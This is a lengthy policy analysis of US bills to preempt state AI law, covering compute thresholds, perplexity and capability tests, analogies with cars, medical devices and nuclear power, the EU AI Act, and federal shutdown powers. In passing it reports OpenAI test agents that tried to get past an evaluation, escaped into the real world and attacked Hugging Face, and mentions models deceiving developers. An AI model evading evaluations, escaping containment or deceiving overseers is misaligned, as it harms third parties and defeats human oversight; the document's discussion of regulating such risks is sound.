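A bill that puts frontier AI under federal control needs a test for what counts as "frontier", because the federal government can't audit everyone who trains a small model. In the Great American AI Act draft, the same test also determines how many models neither government supervises, since the draft bans state rules for every model but imposes federal duties only on frontier models.

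The House of Representatives draft and the existing state laws all start with the computing power used to train a model. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and the House draft treats a general-purpose model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ of these operations, or a hundred million billion billion. This threshold is convenient for lawyers because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the finished model can do.

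The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other substantial change the developer makes later. If company A's model is over the threshold, company B's fine-tuned version arguably is too, even if B's own training took only an afternoon. B might then avoid the federal duties only through the draft's exemption for developers that, together with their affiliates, had $50 million or less in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If a big textbook publisher bought B, the publisher's revenue would count toward that limit, and B could lose the exemption.

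The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft its sponsors released in July, keeps the computing test but changes the financial ones. It looks back over 36 months instead of one calendar year and counts spending on AI development as well as revenue. A "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer would also need a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

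| Law or proposal | Category | Training operations | Financial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | None |
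| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | None |
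| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

The FRONTIER Act gives its threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. A court would presumably treat this as a misprint.

The financial tests can classify the same company very differently. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model above the computing threshold, earns $20 million a year, and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years. The draft would exempt it entirely, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. If the laboratory had no revenue and relied on investors' money, it would not be a large developer under the Act either, because the Act requires both revenue and spending, even though its model could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

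### How fast the line ages

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The draft also counts this later training, so the models would fall below its threshold.

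Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to better training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many different tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. From this they estimated that methods improve about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs roughly a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same abilities. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years.

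*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of a threefold improvement each year, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. The two improvements multiply. The figures below assume, for illustration, that the computing for the first model cost $100 million.

| To match the same abilities | Now | One year later | Two years later |
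|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, if methods improve sixfold a year | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations, if methods improve threefold a year | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost, at sixfold and with cheaper computing | $100 million | $13 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost, at threefold and with cheaper computing | $100 million | $26 million | $6.6 million |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with less than half a percent of the original computing by the time the draft's federal duties expired. These rates are averages over many abilities, and the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly or faster.

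A developer could stay below the computing threshold at any given time through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The draft's definition counts the computing used to train the new model but doesn't mention the computing used to train the model that supplied the answers.

Whether all this makes 10²⁶ a bad threshold depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the few best models at any time, the threshold may keep working for a while, because the leading companies also keep building bigger models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above the line and that several of its smaller Opus models are below it. But Congress would be regulating these models because some of them could help people kill on a large scale. Such a model is just as dangerous if it was trained with less compute, so a threshold based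 on danger has to fall as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

### Officials could only raise it

The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect this reasoning but prevent regulators from acting on it. It directs a new under secretary of commerce to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others. The under secretary must take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold. But the Act allows the under secretary only to "increase" the thresholds, and the review it requires every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

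Increases can be justified because inflation erodes dollar amounts and some models above the threshold may turn out to be harmless. Allowing only increases also protects small developers from an official who wants to regulate more companies. But if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, Congress itself has to amend the law to lower the threshold.

The Great American AI Act draft has a similar weakness. From January 2028, the head of CAISI would recommend new definitions to Congress each year but could not adopt them. If the draft became law in early 2027, Congress would have about two years to act on the first recommendation before the duties expired.

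### Capable models that nobody supervises

Suppose that in 2028 company A uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is as good at attacking computers as the models Commerce restricted in June 2026. Under the draft, A would not have to provide a safety framework, release report or incident report for it, even if another model made A a large frontier developer, because those duties cover only the developer's frontier models. Illinois could not require an audit before the model's release, although it could still regulate any service A built on the model.

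The three state frontier laws would not cover this model today either, because they use the same 10²⁶ threshold. But states would lose the power to lower that threshold or pass a new law with a better test. The loss would be serious if what Anthropic disclosed is typical of the industry, and small if Anthropic's training is unusually efficient.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. He also said that relying on the computing threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That second claim is hard to check because AI companies usually keep their computing figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

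This secrecy makes the threshold hard to apply. McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing went into Claude, so anyone relying on public estimates could have placed some of these models on the wrong side of the threshold. The draft's release reports would not have to state how much computing a model took, so a state attorney general who wanted to know whether a model was in the gap might have to rely on the developer's word.

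Congress could close the gap by limiting the ban on state law to models that have federal duties. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends something close to this, preempting state law only where a rigorous federal regime takes on a particular function, such as testing covered models for catastrophic risk. The drawback is that smaller developers could then face fifty sets of rules on training while the largest developers faced one. Startups would like that even less than the present arrangement, in which state frontier laws mostly don't apply to them.

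### A lower line, or a test of the company

Anthropic's framework also proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Because that could cover much smaller developers, it would apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test covers a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than most companies' proposals for their own regulation. But at the sixfold rate, dividing the threshold by ten offsets only about 15 months of progress.

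In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law single out large developers by features of the business, such as spending on AI research, and regulate the company's conduct as a whole. A regulator would not have to count operations for each model. It could also examine a prototype of any size that the company never meant to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

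One objection to a spending threshold is that small companies can build dangerous models too. After two years at the sixfold rate, the $100 million training run costs $1.6 million. Even with staff and failed experiments, which cost more than the final run, a developer could match an old frontier model for far less than $1 billion. Companies can also rearrange their spending more easily than their computing. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development, so accountants would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a shared data center's cost belongs in the total.

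A company test also fits poorly with dividing regulation by layer, because OpenAI both trains models and runs a chatbot. If Congress took over regulation of everything a covered company did, states could no longer regulate OpenAI's chatbot but could still regulate B's. The test works better for choosing which companies have federal duties than for deciding what states may regulate.

The law firm Cravath lists several other ways to sort models, including by number of users and number of parameters. Neither is promising here, because OpenAI's prototype had no public users when it attacked Hugging Face, and better training can make a model more capable without adding parameters.

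### Perplexity

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. This measure would reflect better training methods as well as bigger computers. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

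Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity to pace themselves. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Nobody suggested using perplexity to divide power between Washington and the states, but it has one clear advantage over computing as a legal test. If a developer found a way to get the same predictions with a sixth of the computing, the developer's legal duties would stay the same because the model's perplexity would not change.

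But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A legal threshold set between their losses would have regulated the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. The scores come from tests run in different configurations, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

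Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a perplexity score depends on the test data and on how a company splits text into tokens. A regulator could reduce this problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. But a developer could still avoid crossing the threshold by pretraining less and relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage this and create new safety risks.

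### Testing what a model can do

Congress could regulate the models that tests show to have dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success. A law could set a capability threshold in advance, as some developers already do in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold of this kind as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

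A capability-based threshold would not become outdated the way the 10²⁶ compute threshold does, but it requires evaluations that work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". A poor result may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to use the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past an evaluation, which suggests that a developer can't always trust a capable model's score.

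A duty to test only dangerous models is also circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the duty applies. Computing or company size could provide an inexpensive first screen, provided that officials could lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

Timing is the bigger difficulty in dividing authority between governments. Before it starts training, A needs to know whose rules apply, but a capability test gives the answer only when the model is finished. If the result put the model below the federal line, a state might then try to enforce rules on training that A had already completed. It is therefore better to decide which government is in charge using a rough screen that A can apply in advance, and to use capability tests to decide how much that government should require.

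## What do earlier divisions of this kind show?

The European Union already splits AI supervision roughly between models and systems, and Congress has split authority over older technologies with the states. For cars, medical devices and nuclear power, the federal government regulates how safely companies make something, and the states regulate much of what happens around it. Companies and states have fought for decades over where to draw the line in all three areas.

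### Cars, until software does the driving

The federal government has set safety standards for new vehicles since the 1960s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes rules on matters such as brakes, and manufacturers certify that their cars comply. Where a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. The states license drivers, write traffic laws, register vehicles and require insurance. Perault's proposal that Washington handle the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models uses almost the same words as federal vehicle law.

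Dividing car regulation between Washington and the states works because a car's maker and its driver are usually different people who make different mistakes. NHTSA can order a recall if a badly designed brake fails, and a state can fine a driver who runs a red light or take away their license.

The best-known dispute of this kind was over car emissions. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Manufacturers argued that California was a special case and that other states didn't need to follow. They began asking for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California seek a waiver, since the industry could handle two standards but not many. That compromise lasted for decades, though in 2025 Congress voted to cancel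 several of California's waivers and the state sued.

Software has now begun to replace the driver. In April 2026 a self-driving Waymo taxi went into floodwater in Texas, and Waymo recalled 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A person's mistake would have concerned one driver and the local police, but this one was a defect in 3,500 cars because the same software drives the whole fleet.

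The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, a problem that state and local traffic law ordinarily covers.

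NHTSA is also adapting standards that assumed a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to let highly automated cars omit the brake pedal. Until the standards change, a company needs an exemption to sell a car that doesn't meet them. Amazon's Zoox got one, but Tesla didn't take part in the exemption process, and Techdirt reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin.

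States still decide whether a car may operate without a driver. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that driverless Waymos could not yet carry passengers in Chicago in November because Illinois legislators were still weighing a pilot program. Rideshare drivers had raised concerns about losing their jobs, which a federal safety agency would not normally consider.

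The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading House bill on automated vehicles, would change the division between federal and state authority. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), offered in February, would require a manufacturer to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system is safe. A state could not then ban the sale of that system, even in part, or require the manufacturer to report crashes to the state. States would keep their laws on traffic, registration, insurance and congestion. They would also keep their authority over the operation of vehicles where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system.

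That last exception would protect very little, because when software drives the car, nearly every rule about operating it relates to how the software performs. Suppose Illinois required a licensed human in the driver's seat of every robotaxi and defended this as a rule about operation. A company whose robotaxis have no steering wheel would argue that the rule bans its product, and could cite the Supreme Court's engine case, where the Court reasoned that a right to sell means nothing without a right to buy. Illinois might rely instead on the exception for traffic laws, but the bill doesn't define that term.

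The bill handles ordinary traffic rules more neatly. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) lists compliance with local traffic laws among the abilities a safety case must cover. A city could still lower a speed limit, and federal law would require the manufacturer to show that its software could obey it. A similar rule for AI would require company A to show that its model could follow the laws of each state where people use it.

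Congress had not agreed on any of this. A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11, and Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers supported the bill, while unions resisted it. In January the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, had objected to an earlier draft's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

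Legislation on automated trucks got further. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that includes rules for these trucks. The federal government already regulates the design of trucks and, through a separate agency, how companies operate them between states (Peters, Fischer and Little 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The committee therefore had less authority to take from the states. It also chose a narrow form of preemption. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the truck agency could set aside a stricter state rule only after finding that the rule had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal rules, or unreasonably burdened interstate commerce.

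The bill would give manufacturers of highly automated trucks a human driver's duties, so a crash victim could treat the manufacturer as the driver. The bill was still pending in September, when Wilson (2026) noted in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that Congress had extended the existing transport law until December 11.

Automated cars are a better comparison for AI than ordinary cars, because a company's software makes decisions the user used to make, whether it is driving a robotaxi or shopping on the user's behalf. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft handles this shift better than the SELF DRIVE text does, because it protects state laws on offering and using AI products without requiring them to be "unrelated" to how the model performs. If Congress added that requirement, most state chatbot laws would be at risk of preemption.

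### Medical devices: how closely did the regulator look?

In 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wide authority over medical devices, partly in response to well-publicized accidents. The same law bars state requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In 1997 Congress added a provision that keeps the FDA from interfering with the practice of medicine. Doctors may use an approved device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, and the states license and discipline them.

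A state can intrude on the FDA's authority while claiming to regulate doctors. In 2014 Massachusetts barred doctors from prescribing Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the FDA had recently approved. A federal judge blocked the order because it undermined the FDA's decision to make the drug available, and the state turned to narrower rules on how doctors prescribed it. Zohydro is a drug, not a device, but a state that banned every use of an AI model would face much the same objection if a federal agency had approved the model.

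The larger dispute was about lawsuits under state law. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, had sold it under a shortcut for devices "substantially equivalent" to those on the market before the 1976 law. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue under Florida law. The FDA had checked that the pacemaker resembled an older one but had not required any particular design, so her design claim would not contradict a federal decision.

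Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when his doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on its label and it burst in his artery. The device had gone through the FDA's full approval process, and Medtronic could not change anything affecting its safety without the agency's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law preempted his claims about the design and label. Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees the person a device has hurt but not the patients it has helped. Patients can still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

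The two cases applied the same clause but came out differently because the FDA had examined one device much more closely than the other. Manufacturers therefore had the strongest protection from state law for the devices the agency had reviewed most thoroughly. Few devices get that scrutiny. In 2005 the FDA gave full approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through a shorter review.

Section 121 does almost the reverse. It would bar state statutes on the development of any model, even one that no federal official has looked at. It would also preserve common-law claims even where a federally licensed auditor had examined the developer's work. An injured pupil could therefore sue company A more easily than Riegel could sue Medtronic, but a state legislature could do less to prevent the injury.

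The comparison with medicine is weaker for regulating use. The FDA reviews a finished product for a stated purpose, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose to review. Patients also usually get a risky device through a licensed professional, whom a state board can punish, but nobody needs a license to use company B's tutor. Leaving the regulation of use to the states would therefore protect people less in AI than in medicine unless the states wrote new rules.

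### Nuclear power: does a state's reason matter?

Nuclear technology began as a federal monopoly. When Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954, it had no established state safety rules to displace. The federal government kept control of radiation safety, and the states continued to decide whether they needed a plant's electricity, what customers should pay for it and how to use their land. A 1959 amendment confirmed that states may regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", which made a state's purpose part of the legal test.

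*Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983) tested this division with a California law that made new nuclear plants wait for a finding on the disposal of their spent fuel. The utility argued that the law was really about safety. California answered that without a permanent disposal site, waste might pile up, force plants to close and leave customers with the bill.

The Supreme Court accepted the economic explanation. The justices declined to search for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. But they wrote that a safety-based ban on new plants would have been invalid, so a state could save such a law by giving an economic reason for it.

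Federal law left more room for lawsuits than for state regulations, as section 121 would. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a jury had awarded $10 million in punitive damages over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, who worked at a nuclear fuel plant. The Court held that federal law did not preempt the award, even though Oklahoma could not have written safety rules for the plant.

The Supreme Court returned to the question of purpose in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Federal law leaves uranium mining on private land to the states, and Virginia had banned it. A company with a large deposit there argued that the ban was really aimed at radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which are federal matters. The company lost 6–3. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, thought judges should not inquire into legislators' motives. Three others agreed only that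 Virginia had regulated mining and that its reasons didn't matter in this case. The dissenters would have let the company try to prove that the ban was a pretext.

A state's purpose can therefore decide the case when the state regulates something inside the federal field, such as building a reactor, but probably not when it regulates something outside that field. This helps states with chatbot laws. If a legislature banned AI tutors for young children because it disliked how companies trained them, the ban would still concern offering a product, which section 121 leaves to the states. A good purpose would be less useful in defending a rule on training data. The state might say that it wanted to protect artists' incomes, but the test under section 121 is whether a law specifically regulates model development, with no exception for economic reasons.

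The states' power over nuclear plants also depends on geography. A state can usually keep a plant out of its territory by refusing permission to build it, but refusing a data center does not keep out models trained elsewhere. A state could still block a data center because of electricity prices or water use. But if it allowed data centers only for developers that tested their models in a certain way, it would be regulating development through a building permit, and section 121 would probably preempt that condition.

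### Europe's two supervisors

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the nearest existing example of a division by layer. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems companies build with those models. Both enforce the same statute, so the Act mainly divides enforcement, whereas the American draft would also divide the power to make rules. Unlike Florida and California, France and Poland cannot write conflicting chatbot rules on matters the Act covers.

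CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, which avoids a problem with the FRONTIER Act, whose computing threshold officials can only raise.

In Europe, company A would answer to the Commission for its model and company B to a national authority for its tutor. The Act requires A to give B documentation explaining what the model can and can't do. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office for help. An American state investigating B would have no federal office with a similar duty to help it.

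When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the system, so it can supervise ChatGPT as well as the model behind it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making this authority exclusive in most such cases. A single supervisor doesn't have to decide whether a bad answer came from the weights or the instructions, which would be a central question in a case against OpenAI under section 121. But two nearly identical AI tutors could have different supervisors because one company trained its own model and the other bought one.

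Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵.

B would come nowhere near that. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If A's model has 100 billion weights and B trains it on 5,000 tutoring conversations of 2,000 tokens each, B uses

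6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is more than a million times too little. The American draft would make B a developer for the same work. A modifier that doesn't know how much computing went into the original uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model presumed to pose systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The European line is much more practical for schools and hospitals, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of what a modification does. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model with very little training and stay far below the one-third threshold. The Act partly makes up for this because its rules on systems apply to the whole product, including the model inside. A national authority can act against an unlawful system even if the defect is in the model's weights. Under section 121, a state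 might first have to prove that it was not regulating development.

Another weakness is that the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026, it was unclear whether this exemption covered the incident.

OpenAI has a good textual argument that the exemption applies, since it was testing, and the model that mainly drove the attack was a prototype it did not intend to release. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents did reach the real world. But that phrase suggests a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these agents escaped.

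A better argument for the Commission is that the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidelines treat as starting with the main training run. The Act would then cover some testing before release. This argument works for a model that the company later sells in Europe, but less well for a prototype that never leaves the company. If OpenAI is right, the European law leaves out the work that the American draft would assign to Washington.

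### The regulator came with the border

In each of the American cases, Congress gave a federal agency substantial duties before or while restricting the states. The 1976 device law did both at once. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the same pattern in other cases, and add that working out the federal rule often shows Congress which state laws it needs to preempt. When food companies wanted national nutrition labels around 1990, state leaders feared that the federal rules would be weak. The first Bush administration was skeptical of preemption but came to support it after legislators wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them.

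A weak federal rule can displace a stronger state one. In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food with a far weaker standard, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect. Congress can also preempt the states while cutting federal regulation, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred them from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. So preemption can last without a federal regulator.

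Federal regulation makes the border between federal and state authority easier to apply. In *Riegel* the Court could compare the patient's claims with a particular design that the FDA had approved. In the nuclear cases it could ask whether an activity belonged to a field that a federal agency actually regulated. For most models, section 121 would give judges no federal decision to compare with a state law, so they would have to work from the definition of development alone. For the largest frontier developers, they could also look to federal safety plans and audits.

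None of these borders stayed where Congress first put it, and the car border moved for a reason that applies directly to AI. NHTSA regulated vehicles' performance for half a century without regulating driving, but automation then made driving part of that performance. Similarly, as companies let models make more of the decisions that users and ordinary software make now, more of what a state calls use will depend on the models' weights. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress can adjust a division like this over time, but the vehicle bills show how long that can take. Companies had been carrying passengers in driverless cars for several years before a House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by a single vote.

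## What could replace a line between layers?

Congress could divide authority without asking whether a state law concerns a model or a product. It could take over regulation of one kind of danger, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or settle one issue at a time as problems appear. In July 2026, one bipartisan group in the House proposed taking over regulation of catastrophic risk, and in November another proposed a federal minimum.

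### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

Seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act draft, its six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains a different ban on state law. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports to governments about safety incidents.

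Outside those areas, states could do much more than under the June draft. The bill expressly preserves laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls. It also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for a state's own use of AI, and most rules for businesses and people who use AI systems.

This answers many of the June draft's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation had worried about losing state protections that, in its view, companies could obey only by retraining their models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a self-harm rule would stay in force even if company B had to retrain its tutor to comply, because the rule doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, had concerns about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption" in a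 statement published by Capitol Releases.

Another critic, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, had a more basic objection. She complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would still set a ceiling in its three areas, and it drops the June draft's three-year expiry date. Its sponsors want a ceiling, and Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says he prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

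The table applies both bills to state rules from earlier sections. It assumes that the FRONTIER Act's ban covers laws that states have already passed, which is likely but not certain.

| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Falls | Falls |
| Hire outside auditors (Illinois) | Falls | Falls |
| Report safety incidents (California, New York, Illinois) | Survives for released models; disputed for unreleased ones | Falls |
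| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Survives | Survives |
| Document training data (California) | Falls | Survives |
| Meet duties for makers of decision tools (Colorado) | Disputed | Survives |
| Do not train models for certain sexual or deepfake content (Texas) | Disputed | Survives |
| Test a tutor's fine-tuned weights for bias | Falls | Survives |
| Direct suicidal users to a crisis line | Survives | Survives |
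| Offer only a tutor that is incapable of encouraging self-harm | Disputed | Survives |

Federal duties would replace most of what the states would lose. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, compared with 15 days in the June draft. They would also have to report a model that deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, a requirement the June draft left out. The bill has no whistleblower protections, but it would leave the states' protections in place.

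### Telling the public and building safely

The scope of the new ban is also unclear, partly because of the word "new". It could mean duties that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep a rule that matched them. Neither reading fits well with the sponsors' wish for a uniform standard, and the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the bill as preempting all three state frontier laws. The sponsors could remove this ambiguity by deleting "new".

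It may also be hard to tell which disclosures concern catastrophic risk. Suppose a state is worried about ransomware attacks on small clinics and requires an AI company to publish how well its model can write ransomware. The same test would help show whether the model could cause more than a billion dollars of property damage, which the bill counts as catastrophic. The company would say the rule relates to catastrophic risk, and the state would say it was meant to protect clinics. States might learn to cite smaller harms as the reason for their AI laws, much as California gave an economic reason for its limit on nuclear plants.

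The ban on incident reporting isn't clearly limited to catastrophes. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure. If a state made B report every time its tutor missed a suicidal message, B could argue that the bill preempts the rule. The exception for minors would save the rule for schoolchildren but perhaps not for adults studying for a high school diploma.

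The strangest gap is that none of the three areas clearly includes an order to build a model safely. All three involve giving information to somebody or letting an outsider check it. A state could not make A publish its plan for keeping control of its models, but it might be allowed to require that A can shut them down completely, as California's vetoed 2024 bill would have done. A state also could not require a safety certificate before release, because the federal bill treats that as a form of auditing, but it might be able to ban the release of models that fail a safety standard.

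A's better argument would be that the state rule obstructs the federal scheme, as Honda argued in *Geier*. A's lawyers would also point out that the bill lets states regulate the use of AI only if they put no "substantive obligations" on developers over training or release. But those words limit an exception to the ban, and a state law that the ban doesn't cover needs no exception.

The bill would therefore block the lightest duties that states have put on frontier developers while possibly allowing much heavier ones. The argument about other states' residents supports the opposite, because a rule on training, unlike a duty to publish, changes the model for the whole country. Congress could add safety standards to the list of banned subjects, but the bill would then lose some of the narrowness that won over critics like Purser.

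### Who can switch off a model?

The FRONTIER Act would give Washington power over deployment as well as development. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions, so suspending A's model could shut down B's tutor.

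In an emergency the secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. If the danger was close enough, the secretary could issue it without warning the developer. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. After that the secretary would need a final order, which would last 90 days and require new findings for each renewal. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

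Under the bill, courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days. Under that rule, they could have ended before Anthropic could challenge them in court on any other grounds.

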